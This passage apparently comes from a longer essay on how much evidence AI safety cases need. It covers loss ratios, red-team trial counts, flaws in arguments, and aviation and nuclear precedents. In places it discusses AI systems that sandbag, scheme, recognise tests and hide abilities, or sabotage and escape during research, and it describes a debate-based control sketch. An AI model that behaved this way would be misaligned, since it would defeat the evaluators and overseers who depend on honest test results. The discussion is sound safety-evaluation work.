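If the standard of evidence depends on the consequences of error, a developer can lower the standard by claiming that its system would do little damage or enormous good. In *Values, Bias and Replicability*, Sikorski (2024) argues more generally that anyone who lets moral and political values into the justification of hypotheses has to accept some notorious practices as legitimate, including bias in favour of whoever funds the research.

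Douglas answers that values may help decide how much evidence is enough but may not count as evidence themselves, so a company's hopes for its product are not evidence that the product is safe. Lusk and Elliott (2022), in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*, agree that treating values as evidence would be wishful thinking. They conclude that critics of the value-free ideal must give scientific assessment aims besides truth. They recommend judging hypotheses, as well as models, by whether they are adequate for a purpose, and a safety case already has such a purpose.

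This rule excludes the crudest bias, but it doesn't fully answer Sikorski. A company could reason correctly from its evidence and still set the standard too low because it values its revenue more than other people's safety. The dioxin slides give some reason to worry. The paper industry, which had money at stake, reopened the question by requesting the 1990 review, and that review led Maine to relax its regulation. This does not show that the pathologists were biased.

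The remedy is for someone other than the developer to judge how serious each error would be. A regulator, or another body that answers to the people at risk, could set the relative seriousness of the two errors before the tests begin, so that nobody can adjust it to fit the results. Betz's concern for democracy also supports this. Rudner's argument shows that the seriousness of an error should influence the standard of evidence, but it doesn't follow that the shipowner has any special authority to decide what the emigrants' lives are worth.

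### Stakes without limit

Some people fear that advanced AI could cause human extinction. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, any chance of it above zero produces an infinite expected loss. Evidence can never completely rule out error, so no amount of it could justify releasing a system.

If extinction counts as an infinite loss, any chance of it makes the expected loss infinite. Holding a system back may also leave some chance of extinction, perhaps because a less careful developer builds one first, or because the world lacks a defence that the system would have provided. The expected loss is then infinite whether the system is deployed or held back, so the calculation recommends neither. Treating extinction as a very large but finite loss avoids this problem, and still requires very strong evidence, but a definite amount of it.

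Rudner mentions a real case with stakes of this order, the first atomic explosion. He wanted to know how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists had demanded, before going ahead, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. He also wondered whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

Another response to extreme stakes is to follow the minimax rule and choose the option whose worst case is least bad. Jeffrey calls this rule a counsel of extreme pessimism. People who follow it act as though nature were an intelligent opponent trying to hurt them, and he sees no reason to think that nature cares what people like or dislike. He concedes that maximum caution is sometimes wise, but says that nobody has explained when.

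His criticism suggests part of an explanation. Unlike a storm, an attacker looks for the weakest target, and an AI system that sandbags hides the abilities that evaluators want to find. Pessimistic assumptions are therefore more reasonable for misuse and deception than for accidents. Even for those risks, the minimax rule ignores how unlikely the worst case is, so a developer who applied it to everything would again end up releasing nothing.

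Very high stakes can still require more evidence than anyone can produce. A developer can then reduce the stakes instead, for example by releasing the system to a few vetted users and keeping the ability to withdraw it. Evidence too weak to justify a public release may be strong enough for this limited one.

### A standard no company can meet

Some AI safety researchers accept that the dangers are extreme but doubt that demanding evidence as strong as a high-assurance safety case will help. Such a case would show that the chance of an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent) is very low. It would have to show that the most capable states could not steal the system and rule out scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. If very powerful systems arrive within a few years, these researchers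 expect companies to fail at both.

They also expect companies to go ahead anyway, because a company that stopped alone for years would fall behind its competitors. They think a relatively careful company would often be right to continue, since it could use its systems to reduce the dangers that others create. On this view, people waste effort on tests that could only ever support a safety case, and should instead look for evidence of danger clear enough to change what companies and governments do, or for easy measures that reduce the risk somewhat.

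The prediction about companies may well be right. OpenAI, for example, treats full safety cases for training as only an aspiration. But the difficulty of meeting a standard is not evidence that the standard is too high, just as the ship is no safer because the shipowner cannot find an inspector before the sailing date.

The claim that a careful company should continue is different because it concerns the harm done by holding back. If stopping would let someone more reckless take the lead, that is a harm of a false positive, and the company needs less evidence. The argument from inductive risk already allows for this. However, every company has an incentive to think of itself as the careful one, so outsiders should assess this harm too. The harm disappears if all the leading companies have to meet the same standard, which gives governments a reason to impose one.

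A standard that companies can't meet can still be useful if they have to report how far they fall short. Suppose a regulator sets a risk limit of 1 in 1,000 and a developer can defend only 1 in 50. The safety case fails, but the regulator and the public now know that the developer wants to impose twenty times the accepted risk. They can then ask whether the reasons for going ahead are good enough, which they would not have known to ask if the limit had been 1 in 50.

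## Calculating how much evidence a cost of error demands

A decision-maker who can estimate even roughly how bad each of the two errors would be can use decision theory to calculate the minimum strength of evidence needed. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) does this for red-team evaluations, in which testers send an AI system requests designed to draw out harmful answers.

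### The loss-ratio rule

Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a dangerous system would do $500 million of damage and that delaying a safe one would cost $5 million. The loss ratio L is the first cost divided by the second, so here it is 100. Releasing the system has an expected cost of $500 million times the probability that it is dangerous. Holding it back has an expected cost of $5 million times the probability that it is safe. Release is no worse than holding back if

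P(dangerous) × 500 ≤ P(safe) × 5,

or, after rearranging,

P(dangerous) / P(safe) ≤ 1/L.

The left-hand side is the odds of danger. With L = 100, the developer may release the system only if those odds are no higher than 1 to 100, which is a probability of just under 1%.

Test results change the odds by multiplying them. By Bayes' theorem, the multiplier is the chance of getting the observed result from a dangerous system, divided by the chance of getting it from a safe one. If the odds before the test are O, the multiplier has to be at most

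1 / (L × O).

Someone who starts undecided has even odds, so O = 1. If L = 100, they need a result at least 100 times as likely to come from a safe system as from a dangerous one.

### What a clean result is worth

Kaur applies the rule to a clean result, meaning a test with no harmful outputs. To work out how likely such a result is, the evaluator has to define "dangerous" and "safe" as harm rates. In the main example, a dangerous system produces a harmful output at some rate p, and a safe one at half that rate. A dangerous system gets through n independent trials cleanly with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, and a safe one with probability (1 − p/2)<sup>n</sup>, so the multiplier is

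[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]<sup>n</sup>.

If p is 1 in 100, each clean trial multiplies the odds of danger by about 0.995, so it takes 915 clean trials to reduce even odds to 1:100. The figures in the first row below are Kaur's, and those in the second row come from the same formula.

| Loss ratio | p = 1 in 100 | p = 1 in 1,000 | p = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |
| 10,000 | 1,829 | 18,407 | 184,193 |

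The cost of error can change the number of trials needed through L or through p. Raising L from 100 to 10,000 only doubles the number, because the first 915 clean trials divide the odds by 100 and the next 914 divide them by 100 again. Lowering p a hundredfold makes each clean trial about a hundredth as informative, so the developer needs about a hundred times as many. Making both changes raises the requirement from 915 trials to about 184,000.

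A worse harm usually justifies a lower p. If each harmful output does 100 times as much damage and p falls from one in 100 to one in 10,000, the expected damage from releasing the dangerous system is unchanged, so L stays at 100 and 92,097 trials are enough. The figure of 184,000 would apply if each output did 10,000 times as much damage. A developer who raises L and lowers p for the same reason may be counting the same harm twice.

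Requiring 915 trials with no harmful output would also be a mistake. A safe system in this example still produces one harmful output in 200 trials, so it would produce four or five in a test of that length and would have only about a 1% chance of producing none. A developer who insisted on a clean result would hold back 99 out of 100 acceptable systems. The rule doesn't require a clean result. Each harmful output doubles the odds that the system is dangerous, and about 138 further clean trials cancel it out. A system at the safe rate would therefore need roughly 3,000 trials on average to qualify. If "safe" instead meant that the system never produces a harmful output, 459 clean trials would be enough.

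Kaur assumes that no one could feasibly run more than 100,000 trials. With L = 100 and even prior odds, even 100,000 clean trials cannot meet the standard for harm rates below about 1 in 11,000. Kaur does not claim that any particular harm, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare, because these rates are largely unmeasured. Kaur also examined eight public test sets. The largest has 2,100 items, which is enough for a rate of 1 in 100 but far too few for 1 in 10,000.

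### The rule of three

A clean result also supports a simpler conclusion, without prior odds or costs. If the true harm rate is 3/n, the chance of n clean trials is about 5%, so an evaluator who sees n clean trials can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for medical studies of more than 30 patients in which nobody had a suspected side effect, but warns that finding no cases does not show that the treatment is harmless. Kaur calculates that a clean result on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, supports an upper limit of about 1 in 174 on the harm rate.

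The rule requires enormous tests for very low failure rates. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that supporting a rate of one in a billion, a target used in aviation, would take about three billion clean runs. It suggests using mathematical proof to rule out failure on most inputs and testing only the rest. If a proof covered all but one input in a thousand, three million clean runs on the remainder would be enough. This works for some ordinary programs, but developers of large language models have no comparable proofs.

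Developers can also get more information out of each request. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each request was to draw out a harmful answer, even if nearly all the answers to it were harmless. They found that the highest of these probabilities rises in a regular way as the number of requests grows, so they could extrapolate from the ten highest in a small test. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value.

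That is impressive for a test a hundredth of the size, but a tenfold error is as large as the step between adjacent columns of the table. When forecasting the single most dangerous request, the method underestimated the risk about a third of the time. It also assumes that the test requests and the later ones come from the same source, and the simulated attackers did not adapt to the system's answers.

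All these calculations assume that the scoring is correct. Developers often use another AI model to judge the outputs, and *Noisy but Valid* (2026) shows how to adjust the acceptance threshold to account for the judge's mistakes. If a judge misses half of the harmful outputs, the developer needs about twice as many clean trials.

### Trials that are not independent

Test writers often produce many requests from one template, and a system that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of items by

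1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the average number of items in a group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With 25 versions of each request and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The developer who needed 915 independent trials would then need about 3,100 requests. Kaur calls this a first-order approximation, but the direction of the correction is certain. Requests that resemble each other make a clean result weaker evidence.

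Published results often omit the data readers need to make the correction. Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 test prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, and on one of the four prompts about half of the responses were bad. The report omits how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which matters more to users because they receive individual responses.

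The same problem arises with expert attackers. If a person sends a hundred messages, each based on the last answer, they have carried out only one trial. A second trial would require a different person who starts over and shares no notes with the first.

Dependence also matters when someone uses test results to predict what a persistent attacker or an autonomous AI agent could do. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a published evaluation in which testers divided a dangerous task into four stages and started an AI agent ten times at each. The agent failed all forty runs. The paper calculates how many stage attempts the agent could make in real use while the evidence still showed, with 97.5% confidence, that its chance of completing the whole task was at most 1%. The limit is 185 attempts if each failure sends the agent back to the beginning,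 but 10 if it keeps its progress.

Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed at a stage in real use than it was from the testers' prepared starting points. The tests did not check this, and it would be false if a hidden common cause determined success at both stages. Suppose that one target in ten runs outdated software, and that every attempt at either stage succeeds on those targets and fails on all others. The chance of getting through both stages is then 1 in 10, but multiplying the two separate rates would give 1 in 100.

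### A test unlike real use

Even a very large number of independent trials can mislead if the test requests differ from the ones people will send. Suppose a system gives harmful answers only to requests in Welsh, and a test of 92,097 requests includes none in Welsh. The test will find no harmful answers, however often the system gives them to Welsh requests. To apply the result to those requests, the developer needs a separate reason to think that language makes no difference.

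Kaur compared the requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, another public test set, with 9,089 requests from real users. The test requests resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real ones, by two measures of similarity. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the real requests came from ordinary users, while the test sets imitate attackers. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing tests.

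### Better tests instead of longer ones

The huge numbers of trials apply to tests in which even a dangerous system rarely does anything harmful, and a test that nearly always exposes a dangerous system needs far fewer. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a team of expert attackers succeeds against 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones. If the team fails, the odds that the system is dangerous are divided by nine, because the team fails against 10% of dangerous systems and 90% of safe ones. Three independent failures divide the odds by 729, which is more than enough for an undecided decision-maker with L = 100.

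Establishing this also requires knowing how often the team succeeds against safe systems. If it succeeded against 85% of them, each failure would reduce the odds by only a third, and it would take twelve failures to reach 1 to 100. Developers often report an attack's success rate, but no one can tell from that figure alone how much can be learned from a failed attack.

Capability evaluations can take advantage of this because they test whether a system has an ability, not how often it uses it. An evaluator can measure how often a test detects the ability by running the test on a reference system known to have it. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such reference systems but almost never report the detection rate. A developer making an inability argument would do well to report it. Sandbagging remains a problem, because if the reference system tries its best and the system under test does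 not, the test will seem more sensitive than it is.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A safety case might report a risk of one in a million. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is only the risk if the argument behind it is sound. The total risk is

(risk if sound × chance it is sound) + (risk if flawed × chance it is flawed).

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 100 risk of catastrophe if it does. The total is

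0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011,

or about 11 in a million. Ten of those eleven parts come from the possibility of a flaw. If the developer did more work within the same argument and brought the stated risk down to one in a billion, the total would still be about 10 in a million.

Ord and colleagues collected evidence that a flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is not pessimistic. One analysis of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. These rates come from other fields, so they are only a rough guide to how often safety cases are flawed.

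A flaw can be an omitted factor. In 1954 American physicists predicted that the Castle Bravo nuclear test would release the energy of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million, mostly because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew. The physicists understood the relevant theory well and knew the stakes were high.

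A flaw in the safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York did no harm. The analysis, done before the collider opened, put the risk of the collider destroying the Earth at less than 2 in a billion per year. It had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere. After the collider had run for five years, two researchers noticed that the analysis had used the Earth's survival as evidence, although nobody could have observed anything else. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower.

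The risk if the argument is flawed matters a great deal, and it is the hardest part of the formula to estimate. A reader who finds a mistake in a safety argument should return to the risk they would have estimated without the argument, rather than conclude that the system is dangerous. That risk may be tiny for a collider, since similar collisions happen constantly in nature, but substantial for an AI system that can already write attack software.

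Unknown flaws could mean that the true risk is higher or lower than stated. Ord and colleagues say that either is equally likely for moderate risks, but that a risk of one in a billion has far more room to rise than to fall. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes the same point about the Large Hadron Collider, for which one physicist spoke of a probability below 10<sup>−40</sup>. Nobody can be sure enough of an argument to treat that number as the actual risk.

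The best remedy is a second argument that does not share the first one's weaknesses. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The physicists who assessed the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes it made would evaporate, and that those that did not would be unable to lose their electric charge. They added that even if both claims were wrong, the survival of dense stars showed that the Earth would be safe. A developer could similarly combine evidence that a system lacks an ability with evidence that its safeguards would stop anyone from using that ability, as long as the two do not depend on the same tests.

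Clean trials can satisfy the loss-ratio rule only if the developer is sure enough that the test can detect the danger. Let x be the chance that it cannot, perhaps because the system recognises the test and behaves well. Assume for simplicity that a safe system never produces harmful outputs. The odds of danger then cannot fall below O × x, however many clean trials the developer collects, because a test that cannot detect the danger would come out clean even if the system were dangerous. An undecided developer therefore has to be more than 99% sure that the test can detect the danger if L = 100, and more than 99.99% sure if L = 10,000. Raising L a hundredfold only doubled the number of trials, but it lowers the limit on x from 1% to 0.01%.

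Such confidence is hard to reach. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* examined a small fragment of an inability argument. The fragment had seven parts, all of which had to hold. If doubts about the parts are independent, a developer would need 99.3% confidence in each part to have 95% confidence in the fragment, and about 99.86% in each to have 99%. The paper describes even 99.3% as very challenging, particularly for parts that depend on judgements about the future.

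### Uncertain priors and disputed costs

The loss-ratio rule requires prior odds, and nobody has a good way to obtain them for a new AI system. With L = 100 and a harm rate of 1 in 100, someone who starts with odds of 10 to 1 that the system is dangerous needs 1,372 clean trials. Someone who starts with odds of 10 to 1 that it is safe needs 458, and at 100 to 1 that it is safe, none are needed. A confident developer could therefore use the rule to justify releasing a system without testing it.

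*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that rough and disputed probabilities are unavoidable in risk management whenever doing nothing is one of the options. That is a good reason to use them, but the developer should not choose the prior odds, just as it should not choose the costs of error. A regulator could set the odds for a whole class of systems, or require the result to hold across a range of odds. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) observe in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that estimates for rare catastrophes tend to produce a very broad range instead of a clear line, and recommend setting thresholds with a margin of safety.

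*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) describes conservative Bayesian inference, which safety engineers can use to avoid specifying the whole prior. The assessor states only how confident they are that the system has no serious faults, and how often it has already run without failing. The method then assumes the least favourable failure rate consistent with those figures. This removes one invented number, but the assessor still has to justify their initial confidence, which is difficult for AI systems because users regularly find faults in them after release.

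The costs are just as open to dispute. A developer might put L at 10 and a critic might put it at 1,000. With even prior odds and a harm rate of 1 in 100, the developer would require 458 clean trials and the critic 1,372. A hundredfold disagreement about costs therefore only triples the size of the test, while the same disagreement about the harm rate to exclude multiplies it by a hundred. The parties would do better to spend their time on that rate, and on whether the test can detect the danger at all, than on the exact value of L.

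Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint, and Kaur acknowledges that its mathematics is elementary and that the result for clean tests dates from 1983. This gives little reason to doubt the sample sizes, which anyone can check with a calculator. The harm rates are less certain, because they are Kaur's assumptions, based on sparse published estimates.

A limited release lowers the stakes and can also supply evidence for a wider one. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that this is in effect how aircraft certification works. Flight tests cannot show that a type of aircraft will go its whole working life without a catastrophic failure, but together with other evidence they can support the first six months of service with a small fleet. If those months pass without a failure, they become evidence for the next six, with more aircraft. An AI developer could expand access in the same way, but only if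 it would detect failures during the early stages and the first failure would not be a catastrophe. A few months without incident are also weak evidence about attackers who are still learning to use the system.

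## Whether a higher standard requires a more detailed model

Under the decision-reversal test, a model must include any factor that could change the decision, so a stricter limit on risk brings more factors into the model. Suppose a risk model omits a route to harm that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding in a given year. If the developer accepts a total annual risk of 1 in 100, the omission is unlikely to affect the decision. If the limit is 1 in a million, the risk from this route alone is 100 times the limit.

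*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* also expects that decisions that could lead to human extinction will need highly detailed arguments. It compares them with aviation, where moving from everyday to very high reliability took far more rigour and evidence. Very reliable systems also tend to be more complex, and their remaining dangers include strange cases that are hard to imagine. A short list of factors would probably miss some of these.

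This is a good argument for covering more dangers, but not for modelling each one in more detail. In *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2017) says that when less is at stake, developers may accept weaker evidence for each claim, for example by running fewer tests. They may not simply drop a claim, because the remaining ones would no longer imply the conclusion. On this view, even a low-stakes case has to cover every concern, and higher stakes mainly call for stronger evidence.

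Rushby discusses an apparent exception in the guidelines for aircraft software. If a failure would have only minor effects, engineers may skip a layer of detailed specifications that normally comes between the requirements and the finished program. He finds it plausible that this layer makes an informal argument more credible by breaking one large step into smaller ones. But he thinks it would not if engineers had proved mathematically that the program meets its requirements. How much the extra detail helps therefore depends on the kind of evidence.

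### A crude bound with better support

A more detailed model also helps only if the developer can find out the values the model needs. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack using an AI system has five steps, and the developer will release the system only if each attempt has at most a 1 in 500 chance of success. One team builds a detailed model but has no data on most of the steps, so it asks experts, who guess that an attacker has a 10% chance of completing each one.

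A second team uses the only good measurement available, which is for the first step, getting past the system's safeguards. Skilled testers made 3,000 independent attempts and all failed, so the team can be 95% confident that the chance of an attempt succeeding is below 1 in 1,000. It then conservatively assumes that every attacker who gets past the safeguards will complete the other four steps.

| Model | Chance of success per attempt | Within the limit of 1 in 500? |
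|---|---|---|
| Detailed, if the guesses are right and the steps independent | 1 in 100,000 | Yes |
| Detailed, if the true figure is 30% for each step | About 1 in 400 | No |
| Detailed, if an attacker who can do one step can do them all | 1 in 10 | No |
| Crude | Below 1 in 1,000 | Yes |

The crude figure is a hundred times as high as the detailed team's estimate, but it gives the developer a better reason to release the system. An attack can't be more likely to succeed than its first step. The last four steps already have a probability of 100%, so nobody can object that the team set them too low, and it doesn't matter whether they are independent. Critics can concentrate on whether the testers resembled real attackers.

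Guessed values also leave more room for wishful thinking. If the detailed team lowers each of its five guesses by a fifth, the result falls by about two-thirds, although no single change looks unreasonable.

### Treating every error as the worst possible

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* uses a conservative assumption in place of detail that nobody has. The sketch concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking experimental data. The developer trains the agent through debates in which one AI system argues for an answer, another assesses the argument, and a simulated human judge determines the reward. If this works, which nobody can yet show, the agent makes errors in at most a small, known fraction of cases, and continued training during use keeps that fraction small.

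A detailed model would describe which errors remain and how much harm each would do. The sketch offers no good way to find this out, so it treats every error as if a highly competent saboteur had chosen it to cause the worst outcome. The developer estimates the smallest number of bad actions that could sabotage a piece of research, then calculates that the agent will make fewer errors than that before the developer resets the agent's data centre, which has no outside connection.

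This assumption replaces only one part of the model. The developer still needs an accurate picture of the data centre to work out how many bad actions sabotage would take. The developer also has to show that false research, malicious code hidden in the output, and the agent's escape are the only dangers.

The timing of errors matters too. Suppose sabotage requires ten bad actions in one run, and the agent takes 1,000 actions per run with an error rate of 1 in 1,000. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in one run is about 1 in 9 million. But a saboteur with the same average error rate could make no errors in nine runs and ten in the tenth, so that one run in ten ends in sabotage. A model that assumes the worst about how harmful each error is, but treats errors as independent, can still badly understate the danger.

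The approach fails when a single bad action could cause a catastrophe, because the claim that a few errors are tolerable then "breaks by definition", as acknowledged in the sketch. A less pessimistic alternative, given in a footnote, is to argue that the training catches the most severe errors and leaves only minor ones. To support that argument, the developer would need the detailed knowledge of errors that the worst-case assumption had made unnecessary.

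### What pessimism costs

Pessimistic assumptions can make a standard impossible to meet. Rushby starts from a simple formula, in which the chance that a system fails on a given occasion is

P(system has a fault) × P(system fails, if it has a fault).

Early regulators of nuclear protection systems seem to have assumed that every system had a fault, so they relied on testing alone. They typically asked for tests showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. Rushby points out that if they had accepted 90% confidence that careful development had left no fault, tests showing a rate below 1 in 100 would have been enough. By the rule of three, that means about 300 tests without a failure instead of 3,000.

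Aviation guidance seems to assume the opposite, that any fault will cause a failure. To meet a target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, engineers would then have to be 99.9999999% sure that the system had no fault, which Rushby calls "completely implausible". Yet he reports that, as of 2017, no investigation had traced an aircraft accident to a flaw in software development. Taken literally, the assumption would have kept a very safe class of systems from flying.

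Pessimistic assumptions can also hide which safeguards matter. In the five-step example, if companies that might be attacked became much better at spotting intruders, an attacker's chance of completing the fourth step could fall from 10% to 1%. The real risk would fall, but the crude figure would stay at 1 in 1,000 because the model assumes that attackers always complete that step. A developer who used this model to plan its spending would spend everything on the first step. The crude model is good enough for deciding on release, but it is a poor guide to making the system safer.

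Worst-case assumptions can also distort comparisons. If the developer assumes the worst about release but is realistic about holding back, holding back may look better in the model even when release would do less harm.

### A second line of argument

Developers can sometimes gain more confidence by adding a second argument than by improving the first. Engineers call the combination a multi-legged argument. Each leg supports the whole conclusion by itself, whereas the parts of an ordinary argument must all hold. Bloomfield and Littlewood, in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, compare this approach to the proverb that two heads are better than one.

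Suppose there is a 5% chance that a developer's argument from testing is unsound. Further tests might reduce that to 2.5%. If the developer instead adds a weaker argument, with a 10% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is only 0.5%, if their flaws are independent.

That condition often fails. Suppose both arguments assume that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use, and there is a 4% chance that it doesn't. Both arguments are unsound if the assumption is false, so the chance that both are unsound is at least 4%. The second argument then removes less than one percentage point of doubt, and the developer would do better to investigate the shared assumption.

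*The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) uses a network of linked probabilities to analyse an idealised example of a two-legged argument. Such calculations show how dependence between arguments matters, but *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any proposed method of calculating confidence would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents usually offer only an illustrative example with a plausible answer, and the percentages above have no stronger support.

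Software engineers met the same problem when they ran differently written programs side by side, hoping that one would work when another failed. Littlewood (2000), in *The use of proof in diversity arguments*, says that claims of independence between such failures "are not believable". Rushby describes a way round this, using a second program that only monitors the main one for unsafe behaviour. Suppose the main program fails on 1 in 1,000 occasions, and the monitor is so simple that engineers are 99% sure it has no fault. The chance that both fail on a given occasion is then at most 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000. The two figures can be multiplied because a monitor with no fault works on hard occasions as well as easy ones. The engineers must still check that one mistaken belief has not influenced both estimates.

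An AI developer could use this method only with a very simple safeguard. Engineers might become 99% sure that a data centre has no outside connection, but they could hardly be as sure that an AI model trained to spot harmful requests will never miss one.

### Long safety cases that missed the danger

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. It exploded, killing all 14 people aboard, although it had been declared safe in its safety case.

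In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) summarises the findings of the official review he led. The Nimrod's original manufacturers prepared its safety case for several hundred thousand pounds. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base took part, and very few knew the document existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation, although 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, were still open or lacked proper mitigation. The document did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in a compartment where fuel and hot pipes were close together.

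Haddon-Cave found similar faults in other military safety cases. Many were long and repetitive, sometimes because consultants wanted to justify their invoices, and they gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. He warned of "a false comfort in complexity" and recommended cases that are succinct, proportionate and easy to understand.

The Nimrod case is a warning against bulky safety cases, but it doesn't show that a less detailed model would have saved the aircraft. The safety case lacked a detail that the people who maintained the aircraft could have helped to supply. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) reports that his review concluded a careful safety case would have prevented the loss.

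Nancy Leveson criticizes the safety case method itself, warning that writers may disregard contrary evidence, a tendency called confirmation bias. Hawkins reports two more of her objections, that writers often start after the design is finished, when it is too late to change much, and that they may treat the task as paperwork. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, says researchers have shown that a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce.

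Leveson has also suggested that regulators who read a safety case adopt its writers' way of thinking instead of challenging it. Ladkin (2014), in the mailing-list thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs do not then suffer badly from the same bias. The question is a fair challenge to anyone who blames safety cases in particular, but it is not evidence that either group is free of bias.

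In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins of the University of York give a fuller reply. They reject some criticisms for resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. They accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk and that the evidence for the benefits of safety cases is poor, consisting largely of interviews, literature reviews and detailed anecdotes. But most other safety activities lack good evidence too, because their effects are very hard to measure. They argue that the useful question is whether safety cases work better than the alternatives, such as detailed compulsory standards, and in what circumstances.

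Both Rushby and Hawkins would counter the bias by making people look for faults. Rushby wants several reviewers with different points of view to search for defeaters, and wants the case to record their challenges and the replies. Hawkins would have the writers themselves stop after each level of the argument to look for reasons it might be false.

Hawkins and Rushby disagree about how to keep the argument short. Hawkins would restrict the main argument to the causes of each hazard. For an insulin pump, it would show why the pump is unlikely to give too much insulin, give too little or cause an infection. Evidence that the testers were competent would go into separate arguments, attached where relevant. Rushby thinks this kind of separation is a mistake because it is associated with accepting steps that do not strictly follow. He would make the claims precise enough that each step does follow,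 and he expects this to shorten the argument.

### Whether the decision-maker understands the case

A safety case can protect people only if the person who acts on it has understood it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* argues that a good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system. Time pressure weakens this evidence, and so does AI-generated text, which can be coherent even if no one has thought it through.

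The paper proposes that decision-makers write a Personal Understanding Statement, a small safety case about their own grasp of the decision. It covers the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision itself and the reasons for framing the decision that way. For each, decision-makers should be able to trace the reasoning, explain it in their own words, predict the effects of a change, challenge the reasoning, and say how they would revise it. Suggested tests include defending the case without help from AI and responding to an AI-generated objection that sounds plausible but contains a logical flaw.

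Decision-makers also list what they do not understand and whether the decision depends on it. A director may not know how a test works internally, which is harmless if only the result matters and there are good reasons to trust the testers. If the decision depends on an assumption the director does not understand, the director must resolve the problem, justify relying on someone who does understand it, or decline to decide. The supporting analysis must also identify the deliberate idealisations in the case and show that each is "true enough" for the decision.

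A team of four tried the method for 12 weeks on a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI agent to write code. Writing the statements made team members admit gaps in their understanding, even though they had worked on the analysis themselves. They designed tests of understanding but did not take them, so the trial does not show whether the tests work.

Demanding more detail at higher stakes may also make mistakes harder for the person responsible to notice, even if the longer case contains more of the truth. According to the paper, the most critical decisions will probably need input from many people with very different backgrounds. A chief executive may then rely on a technical director, who relies on a head of research, who relies on safety engineers. The paper does not settle how the chief executive could justify trusting the whole chain.

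### Choosing between detail, bounds and other evidence

Suppose the limit in the five-step example falls from 1 in 500 to 1 in 10,000, so the crude bound of 1 in 1,000 is no longer enough. The developer could run 27,000 more tests of the safeguards, or add the second step to the model by giving 30 skilled testers everything an attacker would have after getting past the safeguards. If all 30 fail, the developer can be 95% confident that an attacker's chance at this step is below about 1 in 10. Multiplying the two bounds gives an upper limit on the risk of about 1 in 10,000, with at least 90% confidence that both bounds hold.

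Higher stakes justify more detail here because the developer can measure the added factor and needs only 30 tests instead of 27,000. The testers must be at least as capable as the attackers who get past the safeguards, and those attackers are likely to be more capable than average.

If nobody can measure the remaining steps, the developer should leave their probabilities at 100%. A developer can use wide bounds for any factor whose value is unknown, as long as it knows whether higher or lower values are more dangerous and the decision holds even at the worst value. Replacing such a bound with an expert's guess adds detail to the model but weakens the argument.

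At a limit of 1 in a million, more tests and more steps may both be useless. If there is even a 1 in 1,000 chance that the system recognises the tests and hides what it can do, that doubt is too large to meet the limit, and more tests of the same kind would not reduce it. The developer needs evidence that does not depend on the system's behaviour in tests, such as a physical limit on what the system can reach. Without it, the developer cannot defend the claim and would have to restrict the system to uses in which a mistake does less damage.

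## How engineering standards and AI rules tie rigour to severity

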